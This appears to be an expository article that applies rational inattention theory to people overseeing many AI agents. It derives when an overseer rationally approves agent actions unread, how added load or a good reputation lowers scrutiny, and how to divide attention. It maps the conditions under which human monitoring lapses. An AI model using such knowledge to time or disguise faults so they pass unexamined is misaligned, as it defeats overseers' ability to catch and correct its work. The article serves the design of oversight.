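# Rational inattention models of human oversight: how an overseer of many automated processes divides scarce attention

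## What rational inattention says, and why it applies to overseers

Rational inattention is an economic theory about people who have more information than they can take in and choose what to attend to by weighing its value against the effort of absorbing it. Economists developed it to explain why firms and households react slowly to news that anyone can read for free. A person supervising several AI agents (programs that carry out multistep work on their own, such as writing code or handling purchases) is in much the same position once the agents together produce more than one person can read. That person is an overseer, meaning someone who can approve, block or inspect what automated processes do. A process is one stream of that work, whether it comes from an agent, a machine or a queue of decisions.

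*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Sumner, who created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and now works at the AI company Anthropic, had Anthropic's model Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust. For most of eleven days he monitored about fifty automated workflows and read their outputs by hand to look for problems. At the peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added more than a million lines. Reading a million lines at one line a second would take about 278 hours without a break, more than the 264 hours in eleven days. To check the code, Sumner relied instead on a large suite of automatic tests and on other copies of Claude instructed to find faults in each change. When something went wrong, he corrected the workflow that had produced the code rather than editing the code directly. He did read the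 translation guide himself, which makes sense because a mistake there could be repeated in any of 1,448 files.

The same problem arises in smaller cases. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that stop at the same moment with questions for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, the other whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions are easy, but one agent has to wait while the person answers the other. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) proposes that how attention is allocated should now be a central concern in designing oversight, whereas designers of earlier software thought mainly about commands.

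The problem of scarce attention is much older than AI agents. Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) argues that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints the passage, along with Simon's advice to his friends to count the time they spent reading the *New York Times* as well as its price. Simon also argued that a new computer or department reduces the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it gives out. By that test, an agent that saves its overseer an hour of work but gives her two hours of logs to read increases her load.

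Simon measured attention by the time people spend taking in information. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, measured it as a flow of information and treated a person as a communication channel with finite capacity, in Claude Shannon's sense. The person can respond to the world only through the information that this channel carries. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, later explained that economists had been accounting for slow and noisy reactions to news by adding one adjustment cost after another, whereas limited capacity produces both the slowness and the noise with far fewer assumptions. Capacity limits how much information gets through, but the person chooses which information to take in, according to their own aims, and therefore how precisely they know each matter.

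Sims's early examples concerned quantities that vary smoothly, such as how much to spend. An overseer mostly picks from a short list of actions, so the version of rational inattention most useful for oversight is the one for finite choices. Engh (2026) credits Matějka and McKay (2015) and Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) with making that version workable.

### Attention in bits

Shannon's measure starts from entropy, which expresses how uncertain someone is before looking. If a quantity X takes values x with probabilities P(x), its entropy in bits is

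$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x)$$

What an overseer wants to know is whether an action is a fault, meaning an action that she would block if she fully understood it. Write p for the fault rate, the probability before any examination that the action is a fault. With only two possibilities the formula becomes

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When half of all actions are faulty (p = 50%), this comes to exactly 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. When one in a hundred is faulty (p = 1%), it comes to 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. This is the average amount of information the overseer gains by learning for certain whether an action is faulty. It is small at p = 1% because 99 times in a hundred she learns that the action is sound, which she nearly knew already (0.0145 bits), and only once in a hundred does she learn that it is faulty (6.64 bits).

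Real examinations rarely settle the matter. Mutual information measures what they do bring: the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy that remains once the overseer has seen a signal S,

$$I(X;S) = H(X) - E[H(X\mid S)]$$

Suppose that a quick look gives the right answer nine times in ten, for faulty and sound actions alike. At a fault rate of 50% the overseer ends up 90% sure one way or the other. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the look has brought her 0.53. At a fault rate of 1% the same quick look brings only 0.025 bits, and even when it points to a fault, the chance that there really is one has risen only to about 8%. (Many papers use natural logarithms and count in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

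Checking an action with a 1% chance of a fault does not necessarily take a twelfth of the work of checking one with a 50% chance, even though it carries about a twelfth of the uncertainty. In their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) defend mutual information as a measure of attention because it is proportional to the number of symbols a person must receive, provided that the information arrives in the best possible code. A hundred independent actions with a fault rate of 1% carry about 8 bits of uncertainty in total. An overseer who could ask any yes-or-no question about the whole batch would need eight or nine questions on average to identify every fault. But if she has to read a hundred code changes one after another, each takes her as long to read when the chance of a fault is 1% as when it is 50%.

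The review acknowledges this with an example about balls. Telling 49 balls from 51 by looking is much harder than telling 10 from 90, although each is a single yes-or-no question. The two become equally easy only if someone writes the number on the screen. The review also cites an experiment in which people made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual location, which an entropy cost does not predict. Maćkowiak and colleagues regard entropy as a benchmark and expect the qualitative predictions, such as more attention to what matters more, to hold under other cost functions. It seems fair to use entropy the same way for oversight, trusting the direction of a result more than the number of bits.

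Sims also limited the theory to information that is already available to read. A clinical trial of a new drug and a step outside to check for rain each yield one bit if the two outcomes were equally likely, but the number of bits doesn't measure the time or money either one takes. For an overseer, the theory covers reading a log that is open on her screen, but not getting an answer that requires running the agent's code for a day on a test machine.

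### Beliefs, payoffs and the cost of information

Every model of this kind needs prior beliefs, payoffs, and either a cost of information or a limit on it.

The prior is the overseer's belief about the fault rate, which may be wrong. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that the model works just as well with a mistaken prior, but that the mistake does extra harm because it also misdirects attention. An overseer who comes to believe an agent is reliable examines less of its work, so she has fewer chances to find out if she is wrong.

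An overseer's payoffs depend mainly on the loss from a missed fault (L), when she approves a fault, and the loss from a false block (c), when she stops a sound action. Payoffs affect what kind of information is worth having as well as how much. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of someone unsure of a bank balance. If overdraft fees are high, it is worth knowing the balance precisely when it is negative and only roughly when it is healthy.

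Sims (2003) limited attention with a fixed capacity (κ), the most information a person can process in a given period. Most later work uses a price of attention (λ), the cost of one unit of information in the same units as L and c. For a single decision the two are equivalent, because a binding limit implies a price. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes that price, for a manager, as the value of her attention in its other uses. The two approaches differ when several processes compete for attention. With a fixed κ, a crisis in one process pulls attention away from the others, whereas with a constant λ the overseer can process more information at the same price per unit. The review finds the same contrast in finance, where investors with a fixed capacity shift attention from a healthy market to a distressed one and so spread the distress, while investors who face a constant price don't.

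With x for the true state of an action (faulty or sound) and y for what the overseer does about it, her problem is to choose the pattern of signals that maximises

$$E[U(y,x)] - \lambda\, I(y;x)$$

where U is the payoff, and the choice has to be consistent with her prior. She picks what to look for, receives a signal, pays for it, updates her belief and acts. Signals do not appear in the formula because two different signals that led to the same action would be a waste of effort. All that remains is how often each action follows each state, and that is convenient for anyone who has to judge an oversight post: the model's answer comes as a rate of missed faults and a rate of false blocks, both of which one can in principle count. With two states and two actions this is the approve-or-block model, where the best plan is sometimes not to look at all.

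### Choice, fatigue and lack of skill

Records don't show why an overseer approved something without thinking about it, and rational inattention covers only some of the possible reasons.

Rational inattention covers cases where people choose what to ignore. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who use AI tools, found that participants adjusted their oversight to the perceived stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. They readily accepted low-stakes outputs and used the freed attention elsewhere. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports similar behavior among software developers and does not call it laziness.

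The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also described times when their oversight had slipped without their noticing. In a lapse like this, the overseer falls short of her own plan. Fatigue is an obvious cause. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, which are programs that pause an agent's risky actions and escalate them (send them to a person). One guard escalates five actions a day and the other escalates five hundred. The busier guard has the worse outcome because its routine cases draw on the same pool of attention that the dangerous one needs, and each case nudges the reviewer towards approving by reflex. These results come from a model run on scored data, without human reviewers, so they show how the mechanism could work but not how strong it is in people.

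Part of fatigue fits the theory. Maćkowiak and colleagues allow for it by letting each further unit of information take more effort than the last. An overseer who knows she is tired at four o'clock and saves her effort for the risky cases is still choosing where to direct her attention, even though concentrating is harder. The theory doesn't cover an overseer who meant to read a change to the customer database but finds she has already approved it, because she didn't choose to skip it.

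A reviewer can also miss a bug because she lacks skill rather than attention, as one bug from the Bun rewrite shows. The code passed an object to a library to be closed, then immediately released the object's memory. Because the library closes such objects a moment later, it would have used memory that was no longer valid and then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible. A reviewer who didn't know about the delay could study those few lines all afternoon and still approve them. The theory assumes that she can obtain any signal if she gives it enough attention. That assumption fails here, so a modeller has to restrict which signals are available to her.

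Some limits on oversight are harder to classify. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an agent requires an adequate mental model of a large and mixed stream of information, and that cognitive biases also interfere. An overseer can lose track of that stream because she is tired, because she lacks the background to follow it, or because she decided earlier that it wasn't worth following.

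In practice, one can tell the causes apart by what changes them. An overseer who was ignoring by choice starts to look when the stakes go up. A tired one misses more late in the shift than early, even when the stakes are the same, and recovers after a rest. Someone who lacks the skill won't improve with higher stakes or rest, and needs training, a better tool or a colleague who knows the subject. Paying a bonus for every fault caught is therefore a reasonable response to chosen inattention, but it won't help an overseer who doesn't know how a library handles memory. Outward signs are a poor guide to the cause, since *Looks Fine to Me* found no single behaviour that consistently went with good or bad oversight.

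### What "rational" claims

An overseer is rational in this sense if she makes the best use of her limited attention, given her beliefs, what she herself stands to gain or lose, and the time and effort that looking takes.

Maćkowiak and colleagues call the theory an "as-if" model, meaning that people can behave as it predicts without solving an equation. Their example is a personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day and knows which lines to read. She may have thought it out once, or learned it from experience. They expect the theory to describe repeated decisions best and sudden, unfamiliar ones worst, such as a driver's reaction when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. This makes the theory harder to apply to oversight. Routine approvals resemble the CVs, but an agent that does something nobody has seen before is more like the spinning car, and that may well be the case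 an employer most wants the overseer to catch.

A rational overseer can still be unsafe. Suppose that agents take 10,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is a fault. An overseer who approves them all unread lets through about one fault a day, and this can still be her best choice if reviewing them takes enough effort. Her losses from a missed fault may also differ from other people's. If a fault costs customers a million dollars and earns her a reprimand, the L in her decision is the reprimand. Her oversight could then be dangerous even though she is entirely rational, and the remedy would be to change how her job is set up.

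The theory makes predictions about overseers that can turn out to be false. It predicts that an overseer who already examines part of the work will tell faults from sound actions more accurately when the stakes rise or when examining the work takes less effort. If she improves in neither case, the model is wrong about her. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that this will sometimes happen, because attention often depends on factors that a rational model leaves out.

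## When an overseer approves without looking

The usual safeguard for coding agents is an approval gate, which holds risky actions until a person approves or rejects them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* points out that this design assumes a reviewer who is always available and reliable. In a rational inattention model, this means assuming that attention takes her no effort (λ = 0). If λ is above zero, she does best to approve everything unread when the fault rate is below a certain threshold, which a designer can calculate.

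### The approve-or-block model

Suppose an agent proposes actions one at a time, and each is a fault with probability p. The overseer chooses how closely to study each action, then approves or blocks it. She loses λ for each nat of information she acquires, L if she approves a fault, and c if she blocks a sound action. Correct decisions add no further loss.

As a running example, take L = 10, c = 1 and λ = 5. If the unit is an hour of work, a missed fault takes ten hours to repair and a false block wastes one. If she could not look, she would lose 10p on average by approving and 1 − p by blocking, so she would approve whenever p was below c/(L + c), which is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

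When the overseer can inspect an action, it is rarely worth her time to keep looking until she is certain. An action with a 5% chance of being a fault has about 0.20 nats of uncertainty, so becoming certain would take her about an hour on average, while approving it unread would lose her only half an hour. A quicker, rougher look may still be worthwhile.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out the best plan for any finite list of options. When the true state is x, the overseer should pick option i with probability

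$$P(i\mid x)=\frac{P_i\,e^{U(i,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j\,e^{U(j,x)/\lambda}}$$

Here U(i,x) is the payoff of option i in state x, and P_i is how often she picks that option across all states. Economists call this kind of rule a logit and have long used it for choices that look partly random. In this model, the randomness comes from what she has not learned about the state. The ordinary logit, which omits the weights P_i, is the special case in which all the options look alike to her before she learns anything.

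The rule is easier to read as odds. Write q for the share of all actions that she blocks. Her odds of blocking (the chance that she blocks divided by the chance that she approves) are then

$$\text{for a fault: } \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{L/\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{for a sound action: } \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{-c/\lambda}$$

The overseer starts from her usual odds of blocking, and the action in front of her shifts them. In the example, a fault multiplies those odds by e², about 7.4, and a sound action multiplies them by about 0.82. If attention takes more effort, both multipliers move towards 1, so her decision depends more on her usual practice and less on the action.

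Her usual practice is also part of the plan, because q has to equal the share of actions that she ends up blocking once faults and sound actions are added together. With two options this gives

$$q=\frac{p}{1-e^{-c/\lambda}}-\frac{1-p}{e^{L/\lambda}-1}$$

She blocks 12.7% of all actions when the fault rate is 5%, but when it is 1% the formula gives about −10%. A negative share is impossible, so the best she can do is block none.

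### Options that she never considers

The logit rule alone can't show when an overseer should stop looking. An overseer who never blocks has q = 0, which satisfies the rule at every fault rate, even 90%. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, a draft of their 2019 article, noticed that always choosing the same option satisfies Matějka and McKay's condition in any problem. They supplied the missing test, which applies to the options a person never picks.

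For an overseer who approves everything, the test concerns what she would gain by blocking instead. That gain is L if the action is a fault and −c if it is sound. Divide each by λ, take the exponential, and average the two using her prior. Never blocking is her best plan if the result is at most 1:

$$p\,e^{L/\lambda}+(1-p)\,e^{-c/\lambda}\le 1$$

The exponential gives large gains extra weight, because an overseer who looks can save blocking for the cases where it pays. In the example the left side is 0.88 at a fault rate of 1%, so she never blocks and has no reason to look. At 5% it is 1.15, so she should look. Solving for p gives the attention threshold, the fault rate at or below which she approves unexamined:

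$$\underline{p}=\frac{1-e^{-c/\lambda}}{e^{L/\lambda}-e^{-c/\lambda}}$$

The same test applied to approving, for an overseer who blocks everything, gives the fault rate at or above which she blocks unexamined:

$$\overline{p}=\frac{e^{c/\lambda}-1}{e^{c/\lambda}-e^{-L/\lambda}}$$

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) derive the same pair in the electronic companion to *Human and Machine*, their study of how a machine's input changes human decisions. They set the gain from recognising one state to 1, so their formulas contain c/L and λ/L in place of c and λ.

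For L = 10, c = 1 and λ = 5, the thresholds are about 2.8% and 20.4%, on either side of the 9.1% at which an overseer who couldn't look would switch from approving to blocking. Information is most useful to her near 9.1%, where she is most unsure what to do. Beyond the thresholds, nothing she could learn would change her decision often enough to justify the attention it takes.

An option that an overseer never considers may still be the right one. Caplin and colleagues give an example with ten products, exactly one of which is good. Each product is 20% less likely to be the good one than the product before it. At one level of difficulty in learning about the products, the buyer considers only the first three. Whichever she buys has about a 31% chance of being good, and by their formula there is about a 45% chance that the good one is among the seven she never considers. An overseer faces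 the same problem when she knows that one of ten agents has caused an outage and must choose which to stop.

A new option can also lead an overseer to start looking. In an example adapted from Matějka and McKay, an overseer thinks an action is very probably a fault. She can approve it, which is worth 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is a fault, or hold it until morning, which is worth one half either way. She holds everything without looking. Suppose she also gets a button that shuts the agent down, with a large gain if the action is a fault and an equally large loss if it is sound. She has to look before using the button, and because she is looking, she also approves some sound actions that she would otherwise have held. A second "hold" button would not have changed her behavior, because she already knows it does the same as the first.

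### What gets through

The table applies the formulas to 1,000 actions from processes with different fault rates, with L = 10, c = 1 and λ = 5 in every row.

| Fault rate | Faults | Actions blocked | Faults approved | Sound actions blocked | Fault rate among approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 127 | 24 | 101 | 2.8% |
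| 10% | 100 | 411 | 16 | 327 | 2.8% |
| 25% | 250 | 1,000 | 0 | 750 | none approved |

At a fault rate of 5%, the overseer does examine the work, but she still misses about 24 of the 50 faults and blocks about four sound actions for every fault she stops. This is the best she can do given how much time attention takes, so the misses alone don't show that she is careless. Her result is only slightly better than if she hadn't looked. Approving all 1,000 actions unread would lose her 500 hours to wrong decisions. Examining the work cuts that loss to about 342 hours but takes about 120 hours of attention, so she saves roughly 38 hours in all.

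The last column shows the same figure, 2.8%, at fault rates of 5% and 10%, and it equals the attention threshold. To see why, write a for the fault rate among the actions she approves and b for the fault rate among those she blocks. Under the best plan, according to Caplin and colleagues, the two are related by

$$b=a\,e^{L/\lambda}\qquad\qquad 1-b=(1-a)\,e^{-c/\lambda}$$

These are two equations in two unknowns, and p does not appear in either equation. Solving them gives a equal to the lower threshold and b equal to the upper one. The process's fault rate determines only how many actions she approves and how many she blocks.

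Caplin and colleagues compare this with the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence until her belief reaches one of two limits and then acts. In that model, the overseer reads each action until her estimate of the chance of a fault has either fallen to 2.8% or risen to 20.4%. An action from a riskier process starts closer to the upper limit and needs more reassuring evidence before she approves it. But she stops reading at the same limits, because further reading would take more effort than it is worth.

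So one can't rank two processes the overseer examines by the quality of the work she approves. If one agent is wrong 10% of the time and another 5% of the time, the approved work from each has a fault rate of 2.8%. The agents differ in how much of their work she blocks.

By the same arithmetic, a safer process can lose all scrutiny. Suppose a new version of an agent halves its fault rate from 5% to 2.5%. The new rate is below the attention threshold, so the overseer stops reading, and 25 faults per thousand get through, up from 24. She is still better off because she no longer blocks sound work or spends time looking. Someone harmed only by missed faults, such as a customer, gains nothing from the improvement. If the fault rate later climbs back to 5% while she still believes it is 2.5%, 50 faults per thousand get through, about twice as many as before the agent improved.

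Reputation can have the same effect as an actual improvement. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who is deciding whether to hire an applicant and may start from a belief based on the applicant's gender or race. In their example, raising the average quality of a group by 0.2 makes the employer act as if each applicant from the group were better by a further 0.1. Raising it by 0.35 adds a further 0.5, and beyond about 0.4 the employer hires without looking. Similarly, an overseer who judges an agent by the company that made it could come to approve its work without reading it, even if the company's reputation is only partly deserved.

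### How the thresholds move

Here are the two thresholds when one quantity changes at a time.

| Change from the example | Approves unread at or below | Blocks unread at or above |
|---|---|---|
| None (L = 10, c = 1, λ = 5) | 2.8% | 20.4% |
| Missed faults cost twice as much (L = 20) | 0.34% | 18.4% |
| False blocks cost twice as much (c = 2) | 4.9% | 36.3% |
| Attention costs twice as much (λ = 10) | 5.2% | 14.3% |
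| Attention costs half as much (λ = 2.5) | 0.61% | 33.4% |

A higher L, the loss from a missed fault, lowers both thresholds, and the lower one falls much faster. If L doubles, the overseer starts reading at about an eighth of the previous fault rate. She also gives up on bad processes at a slightly lower fault rate than before.

A higher c raises both thresholds. If blocking a sound action holds up a whole team, she needs to be more suspicious before it is worth looking for a reason to block. A designer can lower both thresholds by making blocks less disruptive, for instance by letting the agent try again at once. With c = 0.5, the thresholds fall to 1.5% and 10.8%. She then reads work that she used to approve unread, but she also blocks everything from an agent that is wrong 11% of the time, without reading it.

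Of these changes, only making information easier to acquire (lowering λ) widens the range at both ends. As λ approaches zero, the thresholds approach 0% and 100%, and she examines everything. As λ grows, they close in on 9.1% from both sides, until she decides every case on reputation alone. The thresholds depend only on the ratios L/λ and c/λ, so doubling both L and c has the same effect as halving λ. This agrees with Matějka and McKay's observation that people respond to higher stakes as they would if information became easier to acquire.

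When attention takes less effort (a lower λ), someone with more than two options may drop one as well as add one. In another example from Caplin and colleagues, a buyer chooses between a safe product worth 5.5 and five gambles, each worth 10 or nothing with equal chance. At λ = 30 she considers only the safe product, and at λ = 20 she considers everything. At λ = 2 she drops the safe product, and at λ = 1 she uses it again, as a fallback when she finds that the gambles are bad. Clearer logs might similarly lead an overseer to stop using "hold until morning" for a while, which need not mean the logs have failed.

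The steep effect of L may be unrealistic. With L = 50 and nothing else changed, the attention threshold is about one fault in 120,000 actions, and it is hard to believe that anyone would read through a process that reliable. The effect is so steep because the model uses an entropy-based information cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information costs lead to choice rules other than the logit, and the thresholds would differ too.

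### Estimating p, L, c and λ

A designer can estimate the fault rate by having someone check a random sample of actions more thoroughly than the overseer can. The sample has to include actions that she approved unread. In the example, checking a little over a hundred actions and finding no faults gives 95% confidence that p is below the attention threshold.

The checks must also be able to find faults. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but not in ways that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely. So asking overseers how sure they are is a poor way to estimate p, and an audit that only repeats their tests will probably underestimate it. The designer also needs to know what the overseer believes the fault rate is, since that belief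 determines whether she looks.

The loss from a false block is probably the easiest to measure. Sound work that the overseer has blocked tends to come back as a retry or a complaint, and one can count the hours spent on it. The loss from a missed fault, L, is harder to measure. Past incidents give a fair average for common faults, but the worst faults may have happened once or never, and the attention threshold is very sensitive to L. A designer can at least ask the overseer how likely a fault would have to be for her to block an action she couldn't examine. If she answers 9%, she is treating a missed fault as about ten times as bad as a false block, though her employer may weigh the two differently.

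Nobody can observe λ directly, but for a process that she does examine one can infer it from audited decisions. With a and b again for the fault rates among approved and blocked actions, the two equations above rearrange to

$$\frac{L}{\lambda}=\ln\frac{b}{a}\qquad\qquad \frac{c}{\lambda}=\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

In the example, these are 2 and 0.2. Both thresholds can be calculated from them, and their ratio shows how much worse she considers a missed fault than a false block. To find λ itself, the designer needs to get L or c from another source.

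This is still the weakest of the four estimates. Even if an auditor checks all 1,000 decisions in the 5% row of the table, and L and c are known exactly, the usual 95% margin means λ could be anywhere from about 3.9 to 6.8 and the attention threshold from 1.9% to 3.9%. Fatigue and lack of skill also make an overseer worse at telling faults from sound actions, so they inflate the estimate of λ even when the effort of reading hasn't changed. If her capacity is fixed, λ also rises when other work competes for her attention, so an estimate from a quiet week may be too low for a busy one.

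If an overseer approves everything, there are no blocked actions from which the method can estimate λ. If L = 10, c = 1 and she believes that the fault rate is 1%, we can infer from her record only that λ is at least about 3. Overseers with λ = 3.2 and λ = 10 would both approve everything at that rate and leave identical records, although the first would start reading once she thought the fault rate was above 1.2%, and the second only above 5.2%.

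## Dividing attention among many processes

So far we have set λ, the minimum benefit that justifies another unit of attention, at 5. For an overseer with a fixed capacity κ, λ depends on what else she has to watch.

### Sharing a fixed capacity

The arithmetic is easiest when agents choose quantities instead of proposing actions to approve or block. Suppose a warehouse overseer supervises four agents, which order stock, set prices, schedule deliveries and buy office supplies. Every day each agent proposes a number, and she can change it. Her uncertainty about the best number is Gaussian, a bell curve around her best guess. The loss is quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples the loss.

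Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2014), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, solve this problem for someone who prepares for two contingencies, one rare and one normal. What matters about each contingency is the product of its probability, the cost of an error, and the prior variance (the square of the typical error that the person would make without looking). The same product works for the warehouse if the probability is the chance that an agent's number will matter that day. Call it the weight of process j:

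$$w_j = \text{probability}_j \times \text{cost of error}_j \times \text{prior variance}_j$$

A process's weight is the loss the overseer should expect if she ignores it. Suppose stock orders go out every day, her unaided guess is typically 8 pallets off, and the loss from an error is one hour of work per squared pallet. The stock agent's weight is then 1 × 1 × 64 = 64 hours. If prices change one day in four, her guess is typically 4 percentage points off, and the loss is four hours per squared point, the pricing agent's weight is ¼ × 4 × 16 = 16 hours.

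With Gaussian uncertainty, each bit of attention halves the typical error, which cuts the variance and the expected loss to a quarter. If process j gets κ_j bits, the overseer's problem is to minimise

$$\sum_j w_j\,4^{-\kappa_j}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_j \kappa_j\le\kappa$$

A small amount of the overseer's attention removes the same fraction of a process's remaining loss, whichever process she spends it on. It therefore removes the most loss on the process with the largest remaining loss.

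Suppose the weights are 64 for stock, 16 for prices, 4 for deliveries and 1 for office supplies, and she has 4 bits a day. She spends the first bit on stock, which cuts its remaining loss from 64 to 16, level with prices. She splits the next two bits equally between stock and prices, cutting both to 4, level with deliveries. She splits the last bit equally among stock, prices and deliveries, cutting each to about 2.5. Office supplies get nothing because they never have the largest remaining loss.

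In general, she brings every process that she attends to down to the same remaining loss, θ, and ignores any process whose weight is already at or below θ:

$$\kappa_j=\max\left(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{w_j}{\theta}\right)$$

If she attends to m processes, the level is

$$\log_2\theta=\frac{\sum_{\text{attended}}\log_2 w_j-2\kappa}{m}$$

To find those processes, a designer can calculate θ for the whole list, drop every process whose weight does not exceed θ, and repeat with the remaining processes until no more drop out. For the warehouse, the whole list gives θ = 2, which removes office supplies, and the remaining three agents give θ = 2.5. Information theorists call this method reverse water-filling.

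How the overseer divides her attention makes a large difference. If she ignored all four agents, she would lose 85 hours a day. Giving each agent one bit would reduce the loss to 21.25 hours, and spending all four bits on stock would happen to reduce it by the same amount. The best division would reduce it to about 8.6 hours.

### What a second fleet does to the price

Suppose the warehouse opens a second site with four more agents of the same kinds, and the overseer supervises all eight with the same 4 bits a day. The uncertainties at the two sites are unrelated.

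| Agent | Weight | One site: bits | One site: loss left | Two sites: bits for each agent | Two sites: loss left for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 64 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Prices | 16 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Deliveries | 4 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Office supplies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 8.6 | 4 | 42 |

She needs two bits to bring both stock agents down to the level of the pricing agents. She splits the other two bits among these four agents, which lowers each to 8. Since that is still above 4, she checks deliveries at neither site, though she used to check them at one. Doubling the number of agents makes the total loss about five times as large.

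If her capacity also doubled, the loss would only double, to about 17 hours. A second overseer with the same capacity would therefore save about 25 hours a day. One extra bit a day would save 2.8 hours with one site and 9.4 with two.

This rising value of attention is the link between κ and λ. Near the best division, a tiny extra amount of attention, ε nats, removes a fraction 2ε of whatever loss remains on the process that receives it. The price of attention is therefore

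$$\lambda=2\theta \text{ per nat}$$

Maćkowiak and colleagues derive the same relation by fixing λ instead of capacity. In their example, a manager who sets a price keeps learning until the remaining loss is λ/2, or does not start if the loss is already lower than that. The same rule applies when capacity is fixed, but λ is then found by solving the problem.

λ is about 5.0 with one site, nearly the same as in the earlier approve-or-block example, and 16 with two. Suppose the overseer also has to approve or block an occasional action with a 5% fault rate and the same losses as in that example. (Examining one such action takes about 0.035 bits, too little to change λ noticeably.) When λ is 5, her attention threshold is 2.8%, so she examines the action, but when λ is 16, the threshold is 6.5% and she approves it unread. Over a thousand such actions, the second site raises the number of faults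 she misses from about 24 to 50, although the agent proposing the actions has not changed.

When all the agents need approvals, a designer can find the price by trial. At a given λ, the approve-or-block formulas supply the share of actions blocked (q) and the fault rates among approved and blocked actions (a and b), and each examined action uses

$$H(p)-q\,H(b)-(1-q)\,H(a)$$

nats of capacity, with the entropies in nats. The designer adds this up over all the agents and raises λ until the total fits κ. In the earlier example, a thousand actions with a 5% fault rate use about 24 nats. If the overseer takes on a second, identical agent and still has only 24 nats, λ rises from 5 to about 6.3 and the attention threshold from 2.8% to 3.7%. She misses about 33 faults per thousand actions instead of 24, and this applies to the old agent as much as to the new one.

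A fixed capacity also changes how she reacts to higher stakes. If every loss in the warehouse doubled, θ and λ would double too, and she would divide her attention as before. The approve-or-block thresholds would also stay the same, because they depend only on L/λ and c/λ. Telling a fully occupied overseer that everything now matters twice as much should therefore bring no improvement. Telling her that one process matters more would have an effect, but partly at the expense of other processes. If her uncertainty about prices at a single site doubled, the weight of prices would rise from 16 to 64. Prices would then get 2 bits, stock would fall from 2.33 bits to 2, and deliveries would lose the little attention they had. If she could add attention at a constant λ, she would give prices one more bit and leave the rest unchanged.

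The right version depends on the overseer's job. A constant λ is reasonable for someone who can work an extra hour or pass cases to a colleague, and a fixed κ is reasonable for someone working a shift alone.

### How often to look

The warehouse agents started afresh each morning, but most automated processes keep running, and what the overseer learns about them at nine o'clock is partly out of date by ten.

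In the standard rational inattention model of a changing process, a person receives a little noisy information in every period. Maćkowiak and colleagues show that she reacts later and less strongly to a change than a fully informed person would, and that her mistakes persist for a while. She may benefit from attending to past values as well as the current one if they help predict future ones. For an overseer, this could mean checking whether an agent's error count has been climbing, even when today's count is acceptable.

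People who watch many screens, however, look at one at a time and learn nothing about the others while they do. Engineers studied that problem long before the theory of rational inattention existed. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, treated a person at an instrument panel as a single channel that deals with one source at a time. The person's uncertainty about an instrument grows from the moment they look away, and they look again when it passes a critical level. The model treats uncertainty the same way whether it comes from movement of the pointer or from forgetting where the pointer was, so an overseer who checked an agent two hours ago may need to look again even if the agent has been idle.

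Their simplest rule comes from Shannon's sampling theorem. If a quantity never fluctuates faster than W cycles an hour, then 2W readings an hour are enough to reconstruct its whole path. Each reading has to supply log₂(A/E) bits, where A is the typical size of the fluctuations and E is the error that the observer can tolerate. With K for the time that one bit takes and C for the fixed time that it takes to move to an instrument and settle on it, instrument i occupies her for

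$$2W_i\left(K\log_2\frac{A_i}{E_i}+C\right)$$

Adding this up over all the instruments shows whether one person can watch them. If identical agents fluctuate at most once an hour, with A/E = 8, K = 10 seconds per bit and C = 20 seconds, each needs two 50-second looks an hour, so one person can watch at most 36. Looking twice as often adds no information but doubles the fixed time, which lowers the maximum to 25.

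The experimental evidence is encouraging, within limits. In an earlier experiment, Senders had observers watch four instruments, and Senders and colleagues say that how often the observers looked at them matched the theory closely enough to be useful. The order in which observers moved between instruments matched more closely still. The model predicts that order by assuming that each move is random but more likely to be to a busier instrument. Senders and colleagues also conclude that their own later experiments, taken together, strongly support the simple theory.

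But the four-instrument result made the rule look more general than it is. The observers only had to notice when a pointer had gone too far, not reconstruct its path. The number of looks at each instrument was still proportional to W only because all four signals had the same power and the same limit for a significant deviation. Senders and colleagues also meant the theory for people at peak load, and considered the underloaded observer harder to analyse.

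Repeating such a test with records of an overseer's screen would introduce a distortion, because two looks in a row at the same agent appear as a single long look. If an agent receives half of all looks, its recorded frequency will be only half the true one, so the busiest agents will seem more neglected than they are.

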